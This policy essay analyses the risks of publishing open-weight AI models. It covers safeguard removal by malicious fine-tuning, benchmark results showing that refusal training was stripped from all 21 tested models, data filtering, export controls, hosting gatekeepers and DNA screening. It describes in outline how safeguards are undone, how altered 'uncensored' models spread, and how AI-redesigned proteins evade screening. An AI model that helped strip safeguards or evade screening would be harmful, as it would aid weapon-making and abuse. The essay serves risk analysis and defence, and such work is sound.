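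A simple calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it brings a net benefit of 100. If the model turns out to be dangerous, publishing it does net harm of 600. The expected value of publishing today is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30,

which looks like a reason to go ahead. Now suppose the developer first offers the model for six months on its own computers. The delay costs 10 of the benefit. The trial exposes a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the developer then keeps the weights private. The expected value becomes

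0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 600 = 69.

Waiting would be better than publishing at once even if the trial caught only one dangerous model in five. But if the developer could recall a published model before it did more than 50 units of harm, publishing at once would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and the trial would not be worth the delay. Most software companies can recall or patch a product, so it is reasonable for them to ship first and fix later, but doing the same with model weights is much riskier.

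### Common misuse and rare disasters

Open weights cause harm more as precursor chemicals do than as antibiotics do, because most users are harmless and a few are not. "A few" can describe two rather different situations.

Some misuse of open-weight models is fairly common. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. There are many offenders of varying skill, and each harms particular victims, so making the tools harder to find or use should prevent some of this harm even if the most determined offenders carry on. The American limits on cold medicine had a similar effect, closing a third of the small methamphetamine laboratories.

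The other situation is a rare disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A measure that stops 99 out of 100 would-be users may help little if the one it misses has the skill and intention to carry out an attack. The risk then depends on whether the published file contains the dangerous capability at all.

A safeguard can therefore be useful against common misuse but nearly useless against a disaster. People who argue about whether safeguards on open models "work" often have different harms in mind.

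### Which safeguards travel with the file

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, several kinds of safeguard protect it. Some are part of the weights and travel with the file, but the others stay behind or become optional:

| Safeguard | Where it is | What it does after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, monitoring and bans | The developer's service | Nothing for people who run the model elsewhere |
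| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program beside the model | Works only if the user chooses to run it |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | The weights | Works until somebody removes it |
| Extra training meant to resist tampering | The weights | Makes removal harder, so far not by much |
| Gaps in knowledge left by filtering the training data | The weights | Lasts until somebody teaches the model the missing material |

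The UK AI Security Institute points out that the optional filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that businesses can build them into their own products. A company that puts an open model into a homework app, for example, has good reason to keep the filter on.

Refusal training fails against people who set out to defeat it. Casper and colleagues state that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data. Developers can at most hope to make this expensive.

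High costs prevent less misuse of an open-weight model than of a chemical. If a new method of making methamphetamine costs $10,000, each producer has to pay, but if removing a model's safeguards costs $10,000, one person can pay and publish the altered model for everyone else to use free. People already share thousands of text models altered in this way, so the cost has to deter even the most generous or reckless person who can afford it.

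### A test of 21 models

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove, and have often tested them with attacks they chose themselves. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best known. Its developers tried to break it with 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. Most of the attacks defeated ordinary safeguards, but TAR withstood a wide range of them, and its developers concluded that making safeguards resistant to tampering was a tractable problem.

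Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under a common procedure in *TamperBench*. They used 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of one Llama model with added defences, including TAR. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched through 40 settings for each kind, making up to 360 attempts per model.

They scored the altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. An attempt counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam dropped by no more than 10%. Without this condition, some models looked very dangerous because they agreed to everything, even though they had lost too much ability to be of much practical help.

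All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst attack, far above their starting scores, and the added defences did not prevent this. The score also reflects the quality of the answers, so 0.74 does not mean that a model answered 74% of requests. General training choices did not protect models consistently either. Whether the basic or the more fully trained version resisted better depended on the model family, and the results for Llama-3 and Qwen3 were opposite.

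The right measure for published weights is the worst result from hundreds of attempts, because an attacker can try as often as they like in private and needs to succeed only once. A company hosting a model, by contrast, can notice repeated suspicious attempts and close the account.

The 21 models were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, although the researchers also tested models with 32 and 70 billion. The 2024 tests of TAR covered three hazardous fields, while the new score measures how readily models comply with harmful requests in general, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, they fit the pattern in an earlier review described by Hossain and colleagues, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred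 at most.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences try to stop a model from using hazardous material it has already learned. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it even if the other defences fail.

The UK AI Security Institute tested filtering training data with EleutherAI, a research group, and the University of Oxford. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The institute's researchers consider data filtering and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for open models.

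Hossain and colleagues did not focus on this kind of safeguard, so their result is not evidence against it. A March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found a mixed record elsewhere. Several teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards, but one team found that a version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The effect of filtering seems to last when developers remove material about a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target a narrow scientific topic or a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

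This pattern makes sense because a model can relearn a tendency from a few examples but cannot reconstruct a field of virology so easily. A narrow topic, though, may be easy to work out from related material that the filter left in.

Filtering has drawbacks. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it threw out many harmless documents. Removing a field like virology also leaves the model of little use to people who work in it, such as vaccine researchers. Filtering may not work at all in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to attack. A user can also give a filtered model the missing document and ask for help with it.

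Even so, filtering is the only safeguard in the table that addresses rare disasters. It keeps the knowledge out of the model file, so a person who wants to restore it has to find the material and know enough to train the model on it. That is much harder than getting a model to output knowledge it already contains. Filtering probably suits biology best, where few ordinary users would miss what was removed.

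### Reserve antibiotics and graded release

The WHO's Access, Watch and Reserve groups let a country make common antibiotics easy to get while keeping a few for special cases. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for AI models, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. A rough translation would be:

| Antibiotics | AI models |
|---|---|
| Access: easy to obtain | Publish the weights of models that tests show to add little risk |
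| Watch: more caution | Let the public use the model on the developer's computers, with monitoring |
| Reserve: specialist approval | Admit only vetted users, such as hospital researchers or people who defend computer networks |

Özcan and colleagues expect most models to stay in the open group, though some might never be safe to open. For the most capable models, they suggest that developers let only credentialed researchers download them, as the medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank do with sensitive records. Other users could work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with a model without getting the weights.

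The comparison is weakest in the middle of the scale, where developers offer vetted downloads. A hospital can give one patient a Reserve antibiotic without giving it to the whole town, but a researcher who receives a model's weights can publish them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that none of them does is only 37%. Sandboxes and hosted access are therefore much closer to the Reserve category than vetted downloads are.

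The WHO can move a drug from Access to Watch if resistance rises, but a developer cannot move a published model back to a stricter group. It therefore makes sense to start with the strictest plausible group and relax from there. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers release models in stages and monitor how people use them at each stage.

Hosting a model before releasing its weights is a good way to reveal accidents and common misuse that nobody predicted, but a poor test for rare, deliberate misuse. A careful attacker who knows that the weights will be released in six months has no reason to try anything while the developer is watching, so six months without an incident is weak evidence that such attackers won't misuse the weights later.

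For that risk, developers have to rely on testing the model in the form an attacker would use. The UK institute wants auditors to get full access, retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, and measure what it can do. A threshold based on the model with its safeguards intact would be of little use, since Hossain and colleagues removed the safeguards from all 21 of the models they tested.

There is no agreement on what the thresholds should be. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish. Meta had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model that summer for more safety tests, but it did so under its own rules, without outside oversight. AI developers do not yet have shared categories like those that let doctors argue about how to classify a drug.

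### What a delay can buy

A developer that holds back its weights keeps a capability out of public hands only until somebody else publishes a model as good. Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones vary:

| Source | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 5 to 22 months, depending on the task |
| Casper and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025 research | 6 to 12 months |
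| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Several months |

The sources use different methods, so the table does not prove that the lag is shrinking, but none of them gives a reason to expect a lag of more than a year. If a developer withholds its weights for d months and open rivals need L months to catch up, the delay in public access is the smaller of d and L. With a lag of six months, a developer that withholds its weights for two years delays public access by six months.

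These estimates compare open models with closed ones, which also makes the leading open developers look better than they are. A company about to publish the best open model in the world should ask how far behind the next open developer is, which could be only weeks.

The value of delaying publication by a few months depends on what people do in that time. Suppose a model helps attackers break into computers and causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders have used the same model to find and repair the worst flaws, which takes six months. After that it causes 2 units a month. If the developer publishes at once, the harm over the first year is 6 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 72. If it gives defenders the model six months before publishing it, the harm over the same year is 6 × 2 = 12. If a rival publishes an equally capable model four months into that head start, the harm is 2 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 32, still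 less than half of 72. If defenders do nothing with the head start, the delay only postpones the harm.

Giving defenders early access is a good reason to delay publication briefly when the danger is hacking, because a software company can repair a flaw in days or weeks. Against a biological threat, a government may need years to stockpile masks or develop a vaccine, so a delay of several months gives it little of the time it needs.

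### How much does a release add?

Supporters of open weights argue that a release adds little to what people could already do, since a would-be poisoner has libraries, search engines and older models. They say critics should have to show marginal risk, the extra harm that the release makes possible.

The best experimental support comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because a model may answer exam questions very well and still be little help to a beginner who is contaminating his samples.

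But this is not evidence that AI help has no effect. Suppose half of the participants had AI help, and 10% of people without it would finish the tasks. If help doubled that to 20%, a trial of this size would still fail to detect the difference about six times in ten. The participants were also novices. A person with some training, who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, might gain far more. Özcan and colleagues report a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to significantly help motivated people with average expertise.

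The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers of closed models have warned that their models may be crossing critical risk thresholds, and open models follow within months. The trial is therefore a weak reason to publish the models of 2027, though it is a good reason to doubt alarming claims about the models of mid-2025.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can also miss how small increases accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive releases makes a certain attack 5% more likely than it was before. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds very little risk, but together the releases raise the likelihood by 63%. Comparing a model with existing tools is the right way to judge a single decision to publish, but somebody also has to compare today's risk with the risk at a fixed date in the past.

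Critics have a similar problem, because they can always say that the next model will be the dangerous one, and no trial of existing models can refute that. A fair rule would require both sides to say in advance which test result would change their minds, and a release threshold does roughly this.

### What openness is good for

Research is the benefit of open weights that hosted access replaces least well. Scientists need to look inside a model and alter it to learn why it behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most advanced. The evidence that safeguards are fragile also comes largely from people who could download models and attack them. A developer could let selected scientists work in a sandbox, but it would then control who could scrutinize its model.

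Open weights also limit the power of a few large companies. Any firm can run a published model, so no single supplier can set the price. The scale of use suggests that people value this. By mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, offered more than 200,000 that generate text. The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but ordinary software cannot help anyone make a weapon in quite the same way, and they found few studies of open-weight models.

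The privacy argument for open models is mostly sound. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential documents to anyone. Good contracts and secure hosting reduce the risk of using an outside provider, but they still require trust. Most of this work does not need the most capable model, though, so a rule that held back only the top models would not hurt these users much.

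Publishing a model can help protect political freedom, because someone who depends on a hosted model can lose it overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. Had the models been published, customers could have kept running them. Americans may have thought this a reasonable precaution, but a dissident under a harsher government has more to fear from officials who can cut off her access or read a log of every question she has asked.

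Opponents of publication worry about this same property, because a model that no government can withdraw is useful to terrorists for the same reason it is useful to dissidents. Publishing it helps both, whatever the licence terms. The argument for openness is strongest where misuse is limited and tolerable, and it weakens as the worst case gets worse. It never becomes negligible, because it would also be dangerous if only two or three companies and their governments could use the best models.

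### If others publish anyway

A developer that withholds its model's weights loses customers and influence, and achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model the next month. American software companies made the same argument about encryption, and by 1999 they were largely right.

In 2025, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 model carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights private. That decision did not bind DeepSeek, which published its updated R1 with few restrictions. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks did not measure the hazards that concerned Anthropic, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. Nobody outside Anthropic could check, because the company had not disclosed its tests.

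One weakness of the encryption comparison is that few organisations can afford the computing power to train one of the most capable AI models, whereas a single programmer could write strong encryption at home in the 1990s. A handful of companies in two or three countries could in principle agree on a common threshold, but encryption software had too many authors for that.

Other governments have their own reasons for caution, so they could also show restraint without a treaty. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, says Chinese officials want to spread open models around the world but fear what the newer ones can do in a cyberattack. They were considering export controls by July, a month after the American action against Anthropic.

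So the argument is strong against a long, unilateral ban but weak against a short delay. A developer six months ahead of every open rival can keep its model's capabilities from being openly available for those six months. If its lead is only a week, withholding the model achieves almost nothing, and the developer can do more good by publishing a carefully filtered model that draws users away from less carefully filtered ones.

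### Lighter duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The concession does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model does not need permission to publish the weights, but it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents whether or not it publishes them.

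A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and emphasizes safeguards before release and warnings to the businesses that will use the model. This emphasis is sensible, because a duty to reduce risks after publication would achieve little once the developer can no longer change the copies.

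### American access before release and the First Amendment

The United States has relied on requests and export law. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic that same month, and OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis therefore describes the result as licensing in practice.

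Thirty days of access before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because withdrawing an open-weight model can't fix a problem that testers find after release. The June withdrawal could work only because Anthropic ran the models itself. The same order to the publisher of an open model would have removed one source of the file and left every existing copy in use.

A law that required a licence to publish weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the encryption rules unlawfully restrained a mathematician who wanted to publish source code. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a second appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects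 source code. But a third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

These cases don't settle whether weights are speech. The claim looks weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers read code and argue about it, but nobody can read billions of numbers. But scientists publish weights to share their results, which supports the claim. A narrow rule that required tests for specific dangerous abilities would probably stand a better chance in court than one that let officials refuse a licence as they saw fit.

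### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to their list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposed bans cover technology for generating malicious code with AI. They also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI tools that help find software flaws would be restricted, so exporting the technology would need a licence.

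A ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to restricted AI technology in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026):

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a model abroad through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the rules |
| Supplies a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the rules |
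| Installs the model abroad on its own cloud service | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs the model abroad in other ways, such as on a customer's computers | Licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost at once |
| Uses technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

Installing a restricted model for one foreign bank would thus attract more scrutiny than giving it to the whole world. A policy meant to prevent misuse would do the reverse. The difference makes more sense if the government mainly wants to keep valuable technology from particular foreign buyers while open models keep gaining users abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese companies had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit adoption of their models in other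 countries.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A temporary duty to register took effect as soon as the ministries published the draft, and it lasts until the final list comes into force. Within a week, DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had completed registration. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration for Taking AI Models Abroad* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers open release as well as foreign licensing, and includes models it has not yet published.

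Registration before publication at least happens while officials can still object. The ministry mainly asks exporters for the names of both parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. These facts are useful for a sale to one buyer, but an open release has no particular buyer and no price. The list also does not include a test of what the model can do once somebody has removed its safeguards.

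## Open-weight models after publication: hosts, computing power and physical inputs

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer refuse anyone, but most users still depend on some other company. They download the file from a website, pay a host to run the model, or rent chips and run it themselves. Some of the most harmful uses of a model also require a physical product that the user has to buy from a supplier. Any of these businesses could in principle refuse some customers, as a pharmacist does.

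| Possible gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository (a website that stores weights) | Who downloads which file | To store a model or let someone download it | Another website, or a copy from someone else |
| Host that runs models | Requests, answers and payments | A request or a customer | Another host, or their own hardware |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Who is renting or buying, and how much | Computing power | Suppliers in other countries, smaller models, cheaper machines |
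| DNA-synthesis company | The ordered sequence and the customer | The order | A careless supplier, or a machine of their own |

### Repositories

Hugging Face lets uploaders require users to log in, give contact details and wait for approval before downloading a model. These checks are optional, and someone who has removed a model's safeguards in order to share the result has little reason to require them.

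Hugging Face can also remove a model. In June 2022 it cut off access to GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people had already downloaded the model and copies stayed available elsewhere. Removing a popular Chinese model would achieve even less, because developers often publish the same weights on ModelScope, a Chinese repository.

Removal still helps against casual misuse, but the thousands of altered text models that Casper and colleagues counted are currently easy to find. Uploaders often put "uncensored" in the model's name. A rule requiring such labels would help a school or a business avoid these models, but it would also help everyone else find them. Hosts would probably do better to leave altered models out of public search results and give researchers access on request.

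Download records have a more limited use. *Kimi K3 Goes Open Source Across the Full Stack* (Li, 2026) reports that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting for one Chinese model half an hour before its release in July 2026. A list of their names would be almost useless to the police until they had a suspect in a crime, and the suspect might have copied the file from someone who was not on the list. The American logbooks for cold medicine had the same weakness until Kentucky used them to enforce a tight yearly limit on purchases. A limit on downloads would be pointless, because a user needs to download the model only once.

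### Kimi K3 and the companies that run it

Those developers were waiting for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered it only on its own service from 16 July, then published the weights on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Few people can run the model at home, which makes it a good test of whether hosts could act as gatekeepers.

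Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 104 billion of them at each step. This saves computation but little memory, because the next step may need any of the others. The page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable. Eight of those chips hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars.

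Most people who want K3 will therefore pay a host. Li reports that Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, three companies that run models for customers, had it working on the day of release. Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosts. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) that the customer sends and $15 per million that the model produces.

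A host can see every request sent to the model. It can filter those requests and close the accounts of customers who keep asking for malware. Anthropic's protection of its own closed models shows how much a determined host can do. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences Anthropic announced in October against distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of reasoning text that rivals could extract by 90% to 99%. Its detection system had a false-positive rate below one in 1,000.

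Bulk copying is easier to notice than a single dangerous question, though. Anthropic also warned that if other companies did not adopt similar defences, the copying would move to them. Customers of an open model can switch hosts even more easily, because every host sells access to the same model. Suppose each of seven hosts independently has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous customer. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so a customer who tries them all has a 79% chance of being served. Even if each host has a 95% chance of refusing, the customer still has about a 30% chance.

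Hosts could improve these odds by sharing a list of banned customers. OpenRouter, where one account gives access to all seven hosts, could also refuse a customer on behalf of them all, but the customer could then go to a host directly.

### The $20 million clause

K3's licence gives Moonshot leverage over the larger hosts, although Moonshot apparently wrote it to earn money. Under the clause, which Willison quotes, a business that offers models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. The revenue does not have to come from K3, so the blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects it to catch almost every cloud platform that resells models. A company that only uses K3 internally should not have to pay.

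Moonshot could use these agreements to require filters or customer checks, and refuse hosts that would not accept them. But the clause is about revenue, and Moonshot has little reason to be strict when it needs other firms' computers to meet demand. A host with sales of $5 million does not need an agreement. A new service for customers banned by the big hosts would probably start out below the threshold.

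The clause may matter more to the American government than to Moonshot's customers. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who served in the Biden administration and has argued that courts might not let the government ban downloads of open weights, because the law could treat them as exempt transfers of information. A signed contract with a Chinese company is much more clearly a business transaction. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and sanctions on Moonshot would make the contract illegal. Regulators can therefore end the relationship between Moonshot and hosts that could once have downloaded the weights without permission.

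### What Washington considered and what it adopted

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a possible executive order, considered in 2025, that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked the order. They also blocked a plan to put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off unlicensed American access to them. K3's success revived the pressure for restrictions.

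The order would have made a host liable for weaknesses in the model, such as a hidden backdoor that let someone steal a customer's data. A duty like a pharmacist's would instead concern what the customer might do to other people, and it would apply to American models as much as Chinese ones.

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter from the industry. Li reports that the investment firm a16z started the letter and that Nvidia, Perplexity AI and Ollama were among the signatories. The signatories argued that the most advanced open and closed models should develop side by side, and that open models benefit security, innovation and control over one's own AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells the chips that open models run on, but the other side has commercial interests too. Axios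 quotes a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, the leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

The framework the administration settled in August for testing models before release does not restrict open models that are already public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou reports that by 15 October the government had neither put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation nor banned their models from the commercial market.

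Congress was considering narrower rules. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named developers, including Moonshot. The ban would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Without that provision, a supplier could retrain K3 slightly and sell it under another name. Proving where a model came from may be difficult if the supplier has reason to hide it.

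These bills would protect the government as a customer. They would do nothing about criminals who use K3 against others, except perhaps by discouraging federal contractors from hosting it. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that the models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The report's foreword compares them to Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked. The comparison is only partly fair, because a software company can usually switch models for far less than it costs to replace a telephone network.

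An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, proposes regulating models more like medicines. Chinese and American models could enter the US market only after passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and regulators could withdraw them if a later test found a flaw. Such tests are feasible. British and American government testers evaluated K3's hacking ability while Moonshot was still its only host, and found it significantly below that of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A failed test could keep a model off American hosts' computers, and most businesses would then stop using it, but anyone who already had a copy would still have it.

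### The November rule on remote access

The main restriction the US government adopted after K3's release concerns computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the rule should prevent companies from getting around chip export limits by using data centres in other countries.

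According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres serving companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, and it applies wherever the data centre is located. Data centres that already served such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

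"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's measure of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The rule adds together the performance of linked sites, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

A hacker who rents one server to run K3 is far below this threshold, and the rule would not cover an American or a European no matter how much they rented. It also does not stop an American host from running K3 for American customers. The rule applies based on where a customer's company is located, which a data centre can find out for a large tenant, regardless of what the customer is doing.

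A gatekeeper can only apply a government's rule if it has the information the rule depends on. The June order against Anthropic required a licence before any foreigner could use two models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

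The November rule could slow the next open model, though it does not affect those already released. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A check on a small number of suppliers would then cause a substantial delay, much like the American action against bulk sellers of pseudoephedrine in 1995.

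But restricting chips may also encourage developers to publish their models' weights. Kyle Chan, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that a chip shortage makes open weights more attractive to Chinese developers because other companies can then use their own computers to serve users the developers can't. Chinese-made chips offer another way around the restrictions. Li reports that Huawei had adapted its Ascend 950 chips to run K3 by the day K3 was released.

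The same rule formally abolished an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced four months after its creation that it would not enforce the underlying regulation. American export policy has thus moved from the weights towards the machines that train and run them.

### Cheaper machines and smaller models

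Expensive hardware is a weak obstacle for anyone who can rent it. If a suitable server costs $50 an hour, a week of private use of K3 costs $8,400. The cloud company sees a customer renting a server, as thousands of others do, and normally does not inspect what the customer's programs do.

Buying the machines may not cost much more. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in January 2026, Willison (2026) expected it to run on two $10,000 desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, as its predecessors already had. K3 is about 2.6 times as large, so four such computers would have enough memory. They would be slow and could serve only one or two people at a time, but a criminal gang could afford the $40,000. A host therefore has much less control over a small group with money and patience than over people who want a cheap, fast service.

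This obstacle also shrinks each year. Developers get the same ability out of fewer parameters, train small models on the answers of large ones, and compress the weights. K3's file already uses about four and a half bits per parameter, compared with 16 in a common older format. If the cost of running a model with K3's abilities halved every year, it would fall from $40,000 to $1,250 in five years, about the price of a good laptop. Regulators who rely on hosts should expect to lose control of each level of ability a few years after it first appears, although hosts would still control access to the newest and largest models.

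### Screening orders for DNA

Causing some harms takes more than a computer. Someone using a model's advice to make a dangerous virus would also need biological material, and one way to get it is to order DNA from a company that makes it to a customer's design. The company can refuse the order regardless of which model the customer used, or whether the customer learned everything from a library instead.

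A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and has a specialist examine any close match. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. A university virologist may receive a sequence that the supplier would refuse to send to a private address. Most orders match nothing dangerous, so lawful customers usually lose little time.

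In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. No single fragment was dangerous, but the result shows that a few strict suppliers can do little if the rest are lax.

AI can also help people evade the software. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), used AI to redesign 72 hazardous proteins so that their sequences looked different but might still work. The screening programs missed many of the new versions. The developers then improved the programs, which caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been harmful. The result is still encouraging, because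 suppliers can update a screening program when somebody finds a weakness.

American policy before 2026 relied more on conditions attached to research funding than on a general legal duty. A 2024 federal framework would have required researchers with government funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which proposed binding rules for suppliers. A legal duty would be an improvement because the funding condition does not cover private buyers without grants, who can choose the supplier that screens least.

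Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines, but an owner has more time and privacy to defeat it than a customer who orders DNA from a supplier. As the machines improve, their manufacturers will become as important to screening as DNA suppliers are now.

Hacking requires no comparable ingredient. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with a weakness, and only the target can do much to fix that weakness.

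### What attackers have done so far

The evidence of misuse is strongest for hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks used no new methods and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

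A familiar attack can do more damage if AI makes it cheaper. Suppose a criminal has $1,000 to spend and one attempt in 200 succeeds. At $10 an attempt, he can make 100 attempts and expect an average of 0.5 break-ins. If AI cuts the cost to $1, he can make 1,000 attempts and expect five. The marginal risk comes from the larger number of attempts, and it falls mainly on organisations that have not fixed well-known weaknesses.

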